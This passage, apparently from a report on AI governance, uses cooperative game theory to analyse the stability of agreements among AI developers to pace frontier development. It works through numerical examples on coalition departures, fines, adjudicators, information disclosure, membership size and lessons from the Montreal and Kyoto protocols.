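B and C's best joint reply is for one of them to race and share the proceeds with the other. Splitting up would leave them 1.6 worse off, so A might not believe they would do it. The economist Scott Barrett raised this objection about environmental treaties. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that the threat is rational for parties who look further ahead, because it can bring the defector back. If A returned, B and C would get about 140 again, so splitting up is worth the loss if it has more than about a 3 percent chance of bringing A back. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, makes the same argument formally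 for coalitions that can freely merge or break apart and care only about the final outcome.

Chander and Tulkens accept that the others may tolerate a departure if the party that leaves has little effect on the outcome. The gamma assumption is therefore more convincing for a leading AI developer than for a small one. Grabisch and colleagues describe an intermediate view from the climate literature, in which a country thinking of leaving should work out who else would leave next, rather than assume that the agreement will either stay intact or collapse completely.

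Research on cartels, where firms agree to keep prices high, shows that stability can depend on how members expect the others to react to a departure. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) models a cartel of every firm in the market. The cartel can be stable with any number of firms if each expects a departure to dissolve it. If firms expect no reaction, it can be stable only if there are few firms, demand is low or the firms' costs differ widely.

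Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let a departing coalition assign probabilities to the ways the others might regroup. In their games, the parties are identical and, as in the last table, a coalition benefits when the others stay together. The core is non-empty if a lone party thinks the others are unlikely enough to stay together, and if coalitions expect less favourable regroupings as the number of parties grows. The second condition is plausible because larger groups find it harder to coordinate.

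A designer can apply the same idea to whether C will keep pacing. In the original example, A and B would leave only if they thought C was at least 80 percent likely to keep pacing. The agreement could make this hard to believe by releasing every party from its promises as soon as one leaves. But then a false report of a departure would also start a race.

### Groups that can and cannot bind themselves

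The core assumes that the members of a coalition can carry out any joint plan and pay one another for it. If they can keep a promise to act together but cannot make payments, Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, introduced in 1959, fits the case. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) defines it as a set of strategies from which no coalition can deviate to the benefit of all its members while the other players keep their strategies unchanged.

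Without penalties, the three-developer race has no strong equilibrium. Racing is dominant, so any outcome in which someone paces fails. The open race fails too, because all three developers would rather pace together.

Aumann also studied games that the same players repeat forever. He calls an outcome acceptable if, whatever coalition forms, the other players can stop its members from all getting more than the outcome gives them. Joint pacing meets this condition. If one developer breaks away, the other two can hold it to 49 by racing, and if two break away, the third can hold them to a combined 98. All three together cannot each get more than 70. Aumann proved that the acceptable payoffs are exactly those that strong equilibria can produce in the repeated game, so joint pacing can withstand every coalition in that game. But he measures payoffs as an average over an infinite future, so temporary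 gains don't count. That assumption does not fit a developer that could win a permanent lead with one breach.

The open race fails Aumann's test because all three developers would like to switch to pacing, even though without penalties each would then go back to racing. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, deal with this by assuming that players can talk freely but cannot bind themselves. Any plan to deviate then has to be self-enforcing, just like the agreement it breaks.

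Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* that the definition of a coalition-proof agreement builds up from small groups to large ones. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it would gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. An agreement is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off.

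By this definition, the open race is coalition-proof. The term means only that groups cannot escape the outcome by talking, not that the outcome is good. Moreno and Wooders prove a general result that covers the race. If players repeatedly rule out choices that are worse whatever the others do, and only one outcome is left, that outcome is coalition-proof.

Which test to use depends on what developers can promise one another:

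- If they can sign enforceable side contracts and make payments, use the core.
- If they can hold one another to joint actions but can't pay, use strong equilibrium.
- If they can only talk, use coalition-proof equilibrium.

Two developers might struggle to enforce a secret promise to break an agreement, but a merger or joint venture would bind them openly. A designer who is unsure whether developers can hold each other to such a promise can test for strong equilibrium first, since an agreement that passes that test is also coalition-proof.

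Sometimes no Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, and players need to coordinate their random choices. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, each of them pays player 3 a penny. Players 1 and 2 can gain by jointly deviating from any Nash equilibrium. For instance, if they both choose heads and player 3 chooses tails, they can both switch to tails. The coalition-proof agreement is to let one coin toss decide whether players 1 and 2 both choose heads or both choose tails, while player 3 independently chooses at random. A mediator could do the same for companies by drawing lots and privately telling each one what to do, although Moreno and Wooders also show that a coalition-proof agreement doesn't always exist even with such coordination.

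### A fine that two developers can vote down

The voting rule from the first example is safe against individuals but not against pairs. A fine of 44 deters a developer from racing alone, since it would get 69.4 instead of the 70 it gets by pacing. But a fine needs two thirds of the votes, so two developers that race together can block any fine and get 72 each. Their plan is self-enforcing, since neither would gain by going back to pacing.

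A side contract would make the pair more dangerous. A could race while B paces and votes against the fine, which would bring them 151.2 in total, or 75.6 each after A pays B. The plan fails if the contract can't be enforced, because A might refuse to pay after the vote, and if A paid in advance, B could keep the money and race as well.

Enforceable side contracts raise the reward a regulator must pay to keep the pair in the agreement. Suppose the regulator pays a reward to every developer that paces. If developers can't enforce side contracts, any reward above 2 each is enough, since staying then brings more than 72. If they can, the reward has to exceed 11.2. B would still pace and collect the reward while its partner raced, so the pair would get 151.2 plus one reward by leaving and 140 plus two rewards by staying.

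Barring accused developers from voting would stop two racers from protecting each other, but it would also let a single developer fine both rivals on a false accusation. Even under the two-thirds rule, A and B could threaten to fine C when it had done nothing wrong. If C could escape only by leaving, and leaving would start an open race, C would pay up to 21 to avoid the fine.

Giving the decision to an adjudicator outside the parties fixes this. If the adjudicator imposes a fine of 44 on each developer that races, two developers that race together get 28 each, and a pair in which only one races gets 107.2 in total. Joint pacing then passes all three tests, even if developers outside the defecting group keep pacing. This works only if developers can't escape the fine by withdrawing from the agreement, so each might have to deposit 44 in advance.

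An adjudicator needs access to company secrets, and it will make mistakes. If it misses 20 percent of racers and wrongly fines 5 percent of pacers, the fine has to rise from 44 to about 58. Each developer that keeps its word then expects to lose 2.9 to wrongful fines. Joint pacing is still worth 67.1 to each of them, compared with 49 from an open race.

The adjudicator could also join a coalition. A developer that races alone gains 43.4 if the adjudicator keeps quiet, and could offer the adjudicator almost that much. If a panel of three decides by majority, the racer must win over two members and can offer them at most 21.7 each. The other developers lose 32.2 each from the breach, so they have a strong reason to challenge a suspicious ruling if the agreement lets them see the evidence.

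*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that two developers verify each other's compliance with a deal, without a third-party arbiter. It argues that breaches are easier to observe among a small number of labs, but that setting up and checking each deal still takes resources. Six companies would need 15 deals to cover every pair. Mutual checks also offer no protection when both developers in a pair decide to break a wider agreement together.

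### Which coalitions to test

Six companies and a regulator can form 127 coalitions, too many to examine closely. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) describes a test that uses a list of permissible coalitions. An outcome passes if no coalition on the list has a deviation that benefits all its members. If the list contains only single parties, the test is Nash equilibrium, and if it contains every coalition, the test is strong equilibrium. For an AI agreement, a sensible list lies somewhere between the two and includes at least these:

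1. **Each developer alone.** Work out its payoff both if the others keep pacing and if they race.
2. **Each pair of developers.** Include plans in which only one of them races and pays the other for its vote or its silence.
3. **Developers with common owners, investors or suppliers.** They may find it easier to make side promises stick.
4. **The smallest group that can block a penalty, and the smallest that can impose one.** The first can protect its own members, and the second can threaten everyone else.
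5. **All the developers without the regulator.** They would not gain by all racing, but they might gain by loosening a limit that protects the public. If the limit costs each of three developers 5 more than the pace that suits them best, they gain 15 by ignoring it together.
6. **The adjudicator or auditors and any developer they judge.** Count later jobs and contracts as well as money.
7. **The regulator and one developer.** No bribe is necessary if the regulator simply wants its country's leading company to win. If it excuses A from the fine, A's payoff rises from 70 to 113.4, and B and C fall to 37.8 each.
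8. **The regulator and the established developers against a smaller one.** If they use a safety rule to close C's frontier programme, A and B can split the market and get 105 each instead of 70. The rule might even reduce risk, so the designer should ask whether C could meet it at a reasonable cost.

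## Group departures when members know different things

When a developer invites a less informed developer to leave an agreement with it, the invited developer has to consider why it was invited, as well as what it would get by leaving.

Suppose three developers have agreed to pace, and each gets 70. The risk from racing is equally likely to be low or high, and only developer 1 knows which. Developer 1 can invite developer 2 to leave and race. The table shows what each would get in two cases that differ only in developer 1's payoff at high risk.

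| | Developer 1, low risk | Developer 2, low risk | Developer 1, high risk | Developer 2, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 case | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| The 75 case | 80 | 80 | 75 | 40 |

In the 60 case, developer 1 gains by leaving only if the risk is low, so it sends an invitation only then. Developer 2 can therefore infer from the invitation that the risk is low, so it expects 80 from leaving and accepts. The agreement breaks half the time, even though developer 2 would have expected only 60 from leaving without that inference.

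In the 75 case, developer 1 gains by leaving no matter what the risk is, so it always sends an invitation and developer 2 learns nothing about the risk from it. Developer 2 expects 60, which is less than 70, so it refuses and the agreement holds.

This protection disappears if the developers can pay each other. In the 75 case, developer 1 could offer developer 2 a payment of 7 to leave. Developer 1 would then keep 73 if the risk is low and 68 if it is high. It would therefore make the offer only at low risk, so developer 2 could safely accept. Any payment between 5 and 10 has this effect.

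A badly chosen exit fee can also break an agreement that would have held without one. If the agreement charges each developer 7 for leaving, developer 1 again wants to leave only at low risk, so developer 2 can again trust the invitation and get 73. A fee above 10 keeps both developers in, whatever the risk and whatever payments they make to each other, because leaving then brings them less than 140 in total.

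### How publishing a risk estimate can break an agreement

Suppose a regulator finds out the risk in the 75 case and publishes it. If the risk is high, developer 2 still refuses to leave. If it is low, both developers know they can get 80 by leaving, so they leave. Publication therefore turns an agreement that always held into one that breaks half the time. In the 60 case, publication changes nothing, because developer 2 already learns the risk from the invitation.

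A rough estimate of the risk can be less dangerous than an accurate one. Developer 2 leaves only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the risk is low. Suppose a public test gives a result of "low" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 40 percent of the time when it is high. After a result of "low", developer 2 is 69 percent sure that the risk is low, expects a payoff of 67.7 from leaving, and stays. If a better test gives a result of "low" only 20 percent of the time when the risk is high, developer 2 is 82 percent sure, expects 72.7, and leaves. The risk is high in 18 percent of the cases in which the two developers leave.

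Publishing only warnings of high risk would not help if the developers knew of the policy, because they would take silence to mean the risk is low.

None of this is a good reason to keep risk estimates secret. Customers and the public may need a warning, and the regulator can protect the agreement in other ways, such as the exit fee above 10. But a designer who adds a duty to publish the estimates should recheck the penalties, since the agreement may have held only because the parties didn't know them.

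### Before and after the parties learn their types

Forges and Serrano (2011) distinguish three stages in their survey *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*. At the ex ante stage, no party has learned its type. At the interim stage, each party knows its own type but not the others'. At the ex post stage, every party knows all the types. The developers in the example are at the interim stage when developer 1 sends its invitation.

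An agreement about a limit that nobody has reached is closer to the ex ante stage, when parties can commit to a plan that depends on what they will report later. *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects* (Forges, Mertens and Vohra, 2001) gives the example of research contracts between firms. *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in Exchange Economies* (Forges, 2006) gives an example from public health, in which a government designs a scheme before people know whether they are ill. People who are unlikely to catch the disease may still refuse to take part, so coalitions matter even at this stage.

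Signing early does not stop two developers from making a side deal early too. In the 60 case, developers 1 and 2 could agree in advance to leave if developer 1 later reports a low risk. Developer 1 would report honestly, and each would expect 75. In the 75 case, developer 1 would report a low risk whatever it found, so the plan needs the payment of 7. Developer 1 then expects 71.5 and developer 2 expects 78.5. If they want equal gains, developer 2 can pay developer 1 a separate 3.5 at the start. This payment does not affect developer 1's honesty because it does not depend on the report.

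Early signing does offer a clearer test of whether an agreement will hold. Before anyone has private information, a coalition has a definite worth, which is the most its members can expect from a plan under which they will report honestly. The ex ante core is the set of agreements that no coalition can improve on with such a plan. At the interim stage, when members have private information, what a coalition can achieve depends on how much they tell one another, and game theorists have proposed several ways to model that.

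### How much the members of a group can tell one another

Wilson (1978), in *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy*, proposed two versions of the core. Both start from an event *E*, meaning a set of situations that might be the true one. A coalition objects to the agreement *x* if it has a plan *y* of its own such that

*U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y* | *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, *E*) > *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x* | *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, *E*)

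for every member *i* and every type *t*<sub>*i*</sub> that is possible within *E*. Here *U*<sub>*i*</sub> is the payoff that the member expects, given its type and the knowledge that the true situation lies in *E*.

For the coarse core, *E* must be common knowledge in the coalition, meaning that every member knows the true situation lies in *E*, knows that the others know it, and so on. Members therefore tell one another nothing new. For the fine core, *E* can be anything the members could find out by pooling what they know. An agreement is in the coarse core if no coalition has an objection based on common knowledge, and in the fine core if none has an objection based on pooled knowledge.

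In the example, developer 2 knows nothing about the risk, so the two developers commonly know only that it is low or high. A plan to leave would have to benefit developer 1 at both levels of risk and developer 2 on average. No such plan exists, even with payments, because staying brings the two an average total of 140, while leaving brings 130 in the 60 case and 137.5 in the 75 case. Both agreements therefore pass the coarse test, but they fail the fine test because the developers would gain by acting on the knowledge that the risk is low.

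Wilson found that restricting communication can preserve opportunities for insurance. For example, suppose exactly one of three developers has a fault in its next model, and the delay will reduce its income from 100 to 16. Each has privately tested one rival's model: developer 1 tested 2's, developer 2 tested 3's, and developer 3 tested 1's. Each values an income at its square root, so they dislike risk. They sign a contract that requires the rival that did not test the faulty model to pay its developer 42.

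A developer that found no fault knows the faulty model is either its own or the one it did not test. With the contract, it ends up with 58 either way, which it values at 7.6. Without the contract, it gets 16 or 100, which it values at 7 on average. The developer that found the fault neither pays nor receives anything. This contract is in the coarse core.

Now suppose developer 2 has found a fault in developer 3's model and tells developer 1. Developer 1 then knows it will have to pay, so it would rather drop the contract and give developer 2 10 for the tip, which leaves the two with 90 and 110 instead of 58 and 100. Any two of the developers can identify the faulty model by comparing tests, so no contract with payments passes the fine test. Having no contract also fails, because all three would gain by signing one with a small fee for whoever found the fault. The fine core is therefore empty.

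Developer 1 should ask to see the test records before believing the tip, because developer 2 could gain by lying. If the fault were in developer 1's own model, developer 2 would owe developer 1 a payment of 42 under the contract. By falsely blaming developer 3, developer 2 would avoid that payment and collect the reward of 10.

Dutta and Vohra (2003), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, criticize the fine core because it lets members rely on claims they have no reason to believe. They also think the coarse core allows too few objections, because members can sometimes draw sound conclusions from a proposal itself, as developer 2 does in the 60 case. Their credible core lies between the two. A member's claim to be of a certain type is credible if the member would prefer the new plan when it is of that type and not otherwise. The credible core contains the agreements that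 no coalition can object to on the basis of such claims.

| Test | The 60 case | The 75 case | The 75 case, if payments are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Credible | Breaks at low risk | Holds | Breaks at low risk |
| Fine | Breaks at low risk | Breaks at low risk | Breaks at low risk |

Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra reached a more general definition in 2007 by modelling the secret talks as a game. A mediator plans a breakaway and proceeds in three steps:

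1. The parties privately report their types to the mediator.
2. The mediator contacts a coalition, chosen on the basis of the reports and perhaps by lot, and proposes terms.
3. Each member privately accepts or refuses. The coalition leaves only if all of them accept, and otherwise the original agreement stands.

The agreement fails the test if this game has an equilibrium in which a coalition leaves in some situations. In such an equilibrium, the parties that accept prefer to leave, those that refuse are at least as well off staying, and nobody gains by lying. Members learn only what the equilibrium reveals. According to Forges and Serrano, several other definitions are special cases that differ in what the mediator may do. If the mediator can approach only one coalition and cannot use lotteries, the result is the credible core. If it can draw lots among several coalitions, but each invitation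 may depend only on what the invited parties know, the result is the virtual utility core, which Myerson defined in 2007 using the virtual payoffs described earlier. If an invitation may also depend on what others have told the mediator, the test is stricter still.

For example, suppose that only developer 3 knows the risk, and that an investor with shares in all three developers acts as mediator. If developer 3 reports a low risk, the investor picks one of the three pairs at random and invites it to leave. Developers 1 and 2 don't know the risk, but if they are invited, they can infer that developer 3 thinks it is low and leave on that basis. The virtual utility core does not account for such invitations, so a designer who suspects that developers share an investor or a major supplier should use the stricter test.

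The game also assumes that nobody learns anything from a failed attempt to leave. This is hard to believe of real companies, because a developer that turned down an invitation would know which rivals had tried to leave and might tell the others.

### When an agreement can pass these tests

An agreement that relies on reports has to keep the parties honest, and doing so can use up the surplus that kept groups from leaving. In an earlier example, the pairs of developers were worth 150, 140 and 140, so the full agreement had to produce at least 215 for the core to be non-empty. Suppose it would produce 216 if everyone knew everything, but loses 6 because it must sometimes forgo a beneficial deal to keep reports honest. It then produces 210, and the core is empty. The pairs may avoid such a loss if their members already know each other's private information.

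In the standard model, in which parties trade goods, the coarse core always contains an agreement if honesty is not required. If honesty is required, the coarse core still contains one when there are only two parties, when payoffs are linear, or when no party has exclusive information, meaning that the others can jointly work out whatever any one party knows. Rajiv Vohra showed in *Incomplete Information, Incentive Compatibility, and the Core* (1997, journal version 1999) that it can otherwise be empty, even with only three parties. Any core that lets members share more information allows more objections, so it is empty whenever the coarse core is.

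The fine core is even harder to satisfy. Dutta and Vohra explain that it can be empty with only two parties once reports have to be honest. An agreement in the fine core must complete every deal that would benefit the parties, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem shows that this may be impossible.

Payments can help by rewarding honesty. Forges and colleagues found that the ex ante core is typically non-empty when parties can pay one another without limit. They adjust the payments to make honest reporting each party's best choice without changing any party's expected payoff. But they also constructed an example with unlimited payments in which both the ex ante core and the coarse core are empty. This happens even though the full group is allowed to use lotteries and throw goods away, which can make honesty easier to achieve, and smaller coalitions are not. Their main positive result also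 fails when payments are limited.

Forges points out that one party in the counterexample is fully informed and that its information directly affects the others' payoffs. AI developers could easily be in the same position. If one of them discovers that a widely used training method is dangerous, that information is relevant to everyone's risk. The ex ante core always contains an agreement if payments are unlimited and the parties have independent private values, meaning that each party's information affects only its own payoff and reveals nothing about anyone else's. That condition could roughly hold for the sales each developer would lose from a delay, but not for the risk of a shared disaster.

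Forges also gives positive results that do not require unlimited payments. One covers parties that own different goods and value each good separately. Another covers parties that each own at most one indivisible item, such as a house, and can use only one. Neither setting resembles a market in which developers take customers from one another.

The results showing that the newer cores are non-empty also depend on payments. Dutta and Vohra's credible core is non-empty if parties can pay freely and some honest agreement would be in the core in every situation if everyone had full information. Myerson's virtual utility core is non-empty if payments need to balance only on average, so the parties may sometimes pay out more than they collect. A fund that a regulator tops up in some years and draws from in others could meet that condition.

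### When outsiders' actions affect the group that leaves

Nearly all these results assume that outsiders' actions do not affect a coalition that leaves. This is reasonable for a group that trades goods among its members, but not for developers in a race. Forges and Serrano call the effects of outsiders' actions strategic externalities, and distinguish them from informational externalities, in which outsiders' knowledge affects a coalition. An AI race has both kinds, but Forges and Serrano note that research up to 2011 had, with few exceptions, ignored strategic externalities.

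Whether the investor's plan works depends on what a developer gets if the other two leave without it. Suppose each member of a pair that leaves gets 80 when risk is low. If developer 3 reports a low risk, it has a two-thirds chance of an invitation. The theory assumes that it still gets 70 if the other two leave without it. It therefore expects 76.7 from telling the investor the truth. In the market of the first example, however, a developer that kept pacing while two rivals got 80 each by racing would get only 26.7. Developer 3 would then expect 62.2 from telling the truth and 70 from keeping quiet, so the plan fails.

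Outsiders can also learn from a departure. Suppose each racer in that market adds either about 5.6 or 30 percentage points to the chance of disaster, with equal probability, and only developer 1 knows which. If developers 1 and 2 race while developer 3 paces, each racer gets 80 at low risk and 36 at high risk. Developer 1 therefore wants to leave only when the risk is low, and developer 2 will join it.

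Developer 3 could also race, but it would first have to spend 15 to restart its racing programme. Racing would bring it about 31.7 more than pacing at low risk and 5 less at high risk. The average gain of 13.3 is less than the restart cost, so developer 3 would keep pacing if it learned nothing about the risk. But if it realizes that the others would leave only at low risk, it races too, and all three get 58.3 before the restart cost. Developers 1 and 2 can foresee this, so they stay. A rival may therefore learn enough from a public departure to respond, which it could not do if the departure were secret.

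A general theory has to work out all these inferences at once. Forges and Serrano explain that this is difficult because whether a coalition's members will be honest with one another depends on what the coalition has threatened to do to outsiders, and the threats it can make depend on what its members know.

In 2011, Omer Biran and Françoise Forges found a way around this problem for a limited class of games. They divide the parties into coalitions, and each coalition chooses its best plan given what the other coalitions will do. Members commit to the plan before they learn their types, and payments among them make honest reporting worthwhile. This approach accounts for outsiders' actions and rules out threats that a coalition would not want to carry out. Biran and Forges proved that the resulting core is non-empty for standard auctions, but they assume independent private values. A developer's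 accident risk violates this assumption because that risk directly affects rivals' payoffs.

In 1984, Myerson extended the Shapley value to parties with private information. Each coalition commits to a threat to carry out if the others refuse to cooperate. The threats determine how much each type of each party can claim, measured in virtual payoffs, and the grand coalition then chooses an honest plan that meets those claims. A solution exists for every game in Myerson's model, including games with both kinds of externality. But the solution is a rule for dividing the gains, so a group may still want to leave. Forges and Serrano also say that the threats have a satisfactory justification only when outsiders' actions don't affect the coalition.

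Even without that problem, the solution can give strange results. Forges and Serrano describe an example by Geoffroy de Clippel in which one party contributes only by making it easier for another to report honestly, much as an independent evaluator might. Myerson's solution gives that party nothing, but the party receives a positive payoff in de Clippel's own model, where the parties arrive in random order and negotiate as they arrive.

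In *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, Salamanca (2018) constructs a different problem case for Myerson's solution. Two uninformed players could do well by ignoring a third, informed player and making a fair deal with each other, so one would expect the informed player to get little, but Myerson's solution gives that player a lot. Salamanca therefore requires every coalition's threat to be fair to its own members. The resulting solution is more intuitive but does not always exist.

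Later work that lets outsiders' actions matter is narrower. In a companion paper of the same year, Salamanca compares Myerson's solution with the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value of Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai. The coco value gives each of two parties half of the best total they could expect as a team, plus half of the advantage it could expect in a contest where each tries to do better than the other. Suppose the best total is 160 at low risk and 140 at high risk, or 150 on average, and developer 1's knowledge gives it an expected advantage of 10 in the contest. Developer 1 then gets 80 and developer 2 gets 70. Salamanca proves that the two methods give the same expected payoffs if the parties can verify each other's information when they carry out the agreement. This result covers only two parties, so it does not address groups that leave a third party behind.

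A designer of an agreement among several AI developers therefore can't simply look up the right core. A more practical approach is to take each coalition on the earlier list and work out what its members would conclude from an invitation, and what outsiders would conclude from its departure and do in response.

### Security that depends on other companies

*Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) studies a problem in which both outsiders' actions and private information matter. In its model, a fault such as a data breach can spread between partner firms. Each firm can pay to secure its own operations and to guard against each partner it thinks is insecure. Removing the fault at its source is often cheaper, but the partners may then have to share the cost.

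Suppose it costs each of three linked developers, A, B and C, 20 to secure its own systems and 10 to guard against each insecure partner. A breach would cost A and B 60 each but C only 12. C would not spend 20 to avoid a loss of 12. Yet securing C is worthwhile for the group, because it also saves A and B 10 each. To cover the total cost of 60, A and B could pay 24 each and C could pay 12.

If security measures are private, this arrangement is stable. A developer that left could no longer see what the others were doing. Under the model's assumptions, it would then prepare for the worst by guarding against both, so A would spend 40 on its own instead of 24. No other coalition would do better by leaving either. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that, with private information, some division of the costs is always in the core.

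If security measures are public, A can leave the agreement, and B and C would still secure C's systems together because that costs 20 and saves them 22. A could see that B and C are secure and would spend only 20. B could do the same if A stayed, so neither A nor B has a reason to contribute to C's cost. C won't pay more than 12 of that cost itself, so the agreement fails. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan find that if some public information makes full cooperation unstable, adding more never makes it stable again.

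The result depends heavily on the worst-case assumption. A developer that expected B and C to go on securing their systems would be tempted to leave even if it couldn't observe them. The model also includes no benefit from finishing first, so it applies better to joint security work than to an agreement on the pace of development. For joint security work, the remedy may be to disclose security measures only to developers that contribute their share, although a company's customers and regulators may need the same information.

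Developers might also want to settle the costs through separate deals between partners instead of using a central fund. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan tested a stable and fair way of doing this on 50 real networks of food companies, with simulated costs. It was possible in 56.7 percent of the simulations overall, and in 74.3 percent for a network where every link ran through one central company. It was possible in only 2.6 and 4 percent for two networks where six companies were all linked to one another.

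## How many developers will join, and what outsiders do

Outsiders to a pacing agreement, like A in the security example, benefit from the members' efforts without sharing the burden. A designer therefore has to work out how many developers will join if they are free to stay out, and what the rest will do.

### Internal and external stability

The standard tests come from research on cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms jointly hold back output to raise the price, while the others sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, whose promoters could expect other firms to offer "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

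But a member that leaves also loses something, because output rises and the price falls. Two conditions determine whether a cartel lasts:

- Internal stability: no member would gain by leaving while the others stay.
- External stability: no outsider would gain by joining.

A firm that would do equally well inside or outside the cartel is assumed to stay where it is. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of identical firms, some cartel always passes both tests. Such a cartel forms if firms join one at a time, starting from a single firm, until the next would not gain by joining. The last firm to join then has no reason to leave. But if the industry consists of countless tiny firms, one departure doesn't affect the price, and no cartel is stable. In their worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

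Environmental economists later applied the same tests to treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource and no third party can enforce the agreement. According to Grabisch and colleagues, only two or three countries typically joined in the early models.

### Why only three of six developers join

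Suppose six identical developers each choose how much effort to put into safety. Everyone benefits from the total effort *Q*, but each pays for its own effort *q*, so each gets

*Q* − *q*<sup>2</sup>/2

One more unit of effort brings an outsider a benefit of 1 and costs it *q*, so it stops at 1. A coalition of *s* members counts the benefit to all of them, which is *s* per unit, so each member supplies *s*. Total effort is then *s*<sup>2</sup> + (6 − *s*), and the payoffs are

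- for each member, *s*<sup>2</sup>/2 − *s* + 6
- for each outsider, *s*<sup>2</sup> − *s* + 5.5

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.5 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 18 | – | 25.5 |

If all six developers cooperate, each gets 18, but any one of them could get 25.5 by leaving. Members of an agreement of five or four would also gain by leaving. An agreement of three is internally stable because a member gets 7.5 whether it stays or leaves. It is also externally stable because an outsider gets 11.5 and would get only 10 by joining. Three is therefore the largest stable size, though an agreement of two is also internally and externally stable.

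A member that leaves an agreement of *s* developers gains (*s* − 1)(*s* − 3)/2. This is positive whenever *s* is above three, so three is the limit however many developers there are in total. An agreement of three achieves 32 percent of the possible gain from cooperation when there are six developers, but only 3 percent when there are twenty, which fits Barrett's conclusion about large groups.

This result assumes that the developers are identical, that they can't pay one another, and that a developer thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. Other assumptions change the number somewhat. Grabisch and colleagues cite a model by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis in which benefits and costs are both quadratic and at most four countries join. Larger agreements are possible when countries differ, but in a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw these larger agreements include countries that contribute little,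 so emissions barely fall. The number of members alone is therefore not a good measure of success.

The example also leaves out competition for sales. Each member of a three-member agreement is only 2 better off than with no agreement. If outsiders used the members' restraint to take sales worth more than 2 from each member, the members would be better off with no agreement.

### Clauses that make the agreement depend on its membership

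Suppose the six developers sign an agreement that ends if any of them leaves. A developer that believes the agreement would end expects 5.5 from leaving, so it stays and gets 18. The gamma-core is based on the same assumption that the others will split up. But once one developer has left, the remaining five get 13.5 each if they continue without it and only 5.5 each if they stop. A developer that thinks they are more than 62.5 percent likely to continue does better by leaving.

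Barrett's second model addresses this problem by considering only renegotiation-proof agreements, meaning those the parties would not prefer to renegotiate when a punishment is due. The clause is not renegotiation-proof. A regulator could make the clause more believable by giving the developers a permission to cooperate that lapses if anyone leaves, provided the regulator would not then issue a new one.

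A minimum-participation clause brings an agreement into force only when enough parties have joined. If the minimum is five, each of the first five developers has a good reason to join, because if it refuses, the agreement fails and it gets 5.5 instead of 13.5. The sixth stays out and gets 25.5. Every developer would rather stay out while five others join, so they may all wait for the others to sign first.

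### Looking more than one step ahead

A developer might also consider who else would leave after it did. If one member leaves an agreement of four, the other three stay, and the one that left gets 11.5 instead of 10. An agreement of four is therefore unstable. If one member leaves an agreement of five, the remaining four will lose another member for the same reason. The first to leave then gets 11.5, less than the 13.5 it had as a member, so an agreement of five is stable when developers look ahead, which economists call farsighted stability.

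An agreement of six still fails, because a member that left would get 25.5 while the other five kept their agreement. But five members achieve 80 percent of the possible gain, compared with 32 percent for three. An agreement of three could also grow to five if two outsiders joined at the same time, since each would get 13.5 instead of 11.5.

This reasoning holds only if developers predict one another correctly and respond quickly. The first member to leave gets 17.5 until the second leaves. If that period makes up more than a third of the time the first member cares about, it gains by leaving.

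The exact number also depends on how the calculation treats a tie. A member of an agreement of three does equally well by staying or leaving, and the calculation assumes that it stays. If it left, the agreement would shrink to two, and the same reasoning would make agreements of four and six stable. Foresight can therefore support a much larger agreement, but a designer should not rely on the exact size a model predicts.

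### Two environmental treaties

Barrett (1999) counts both ozone depletion and climate change among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma in their simplest form, but the treaties on them have had very different histories. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts members' trade in those chemicals with countries that haven't joined. A fund set up a few years later helps poorer members pay for the phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

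The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries and had no comparable trade restrictions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada joined and later withdrew.

Both treaties had minimum-participation clauses. To take effect, Montreal needed 11 countries that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Kyoto needed 55 countries, including enough industrialized ones to account for at least 55 percent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions. Both met their minimums, so these clauses don't explain the difference in their results. Montreal's trade restrictions and payments probably helped, but replacing the chemicals was also much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. Two treaties are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

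Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He instead recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Developers could similarly make one agreement about models that help with cyberattacks and another about models that help build their successors. A company that refused one might still sign the other.

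### When nobody knows where the danger begins

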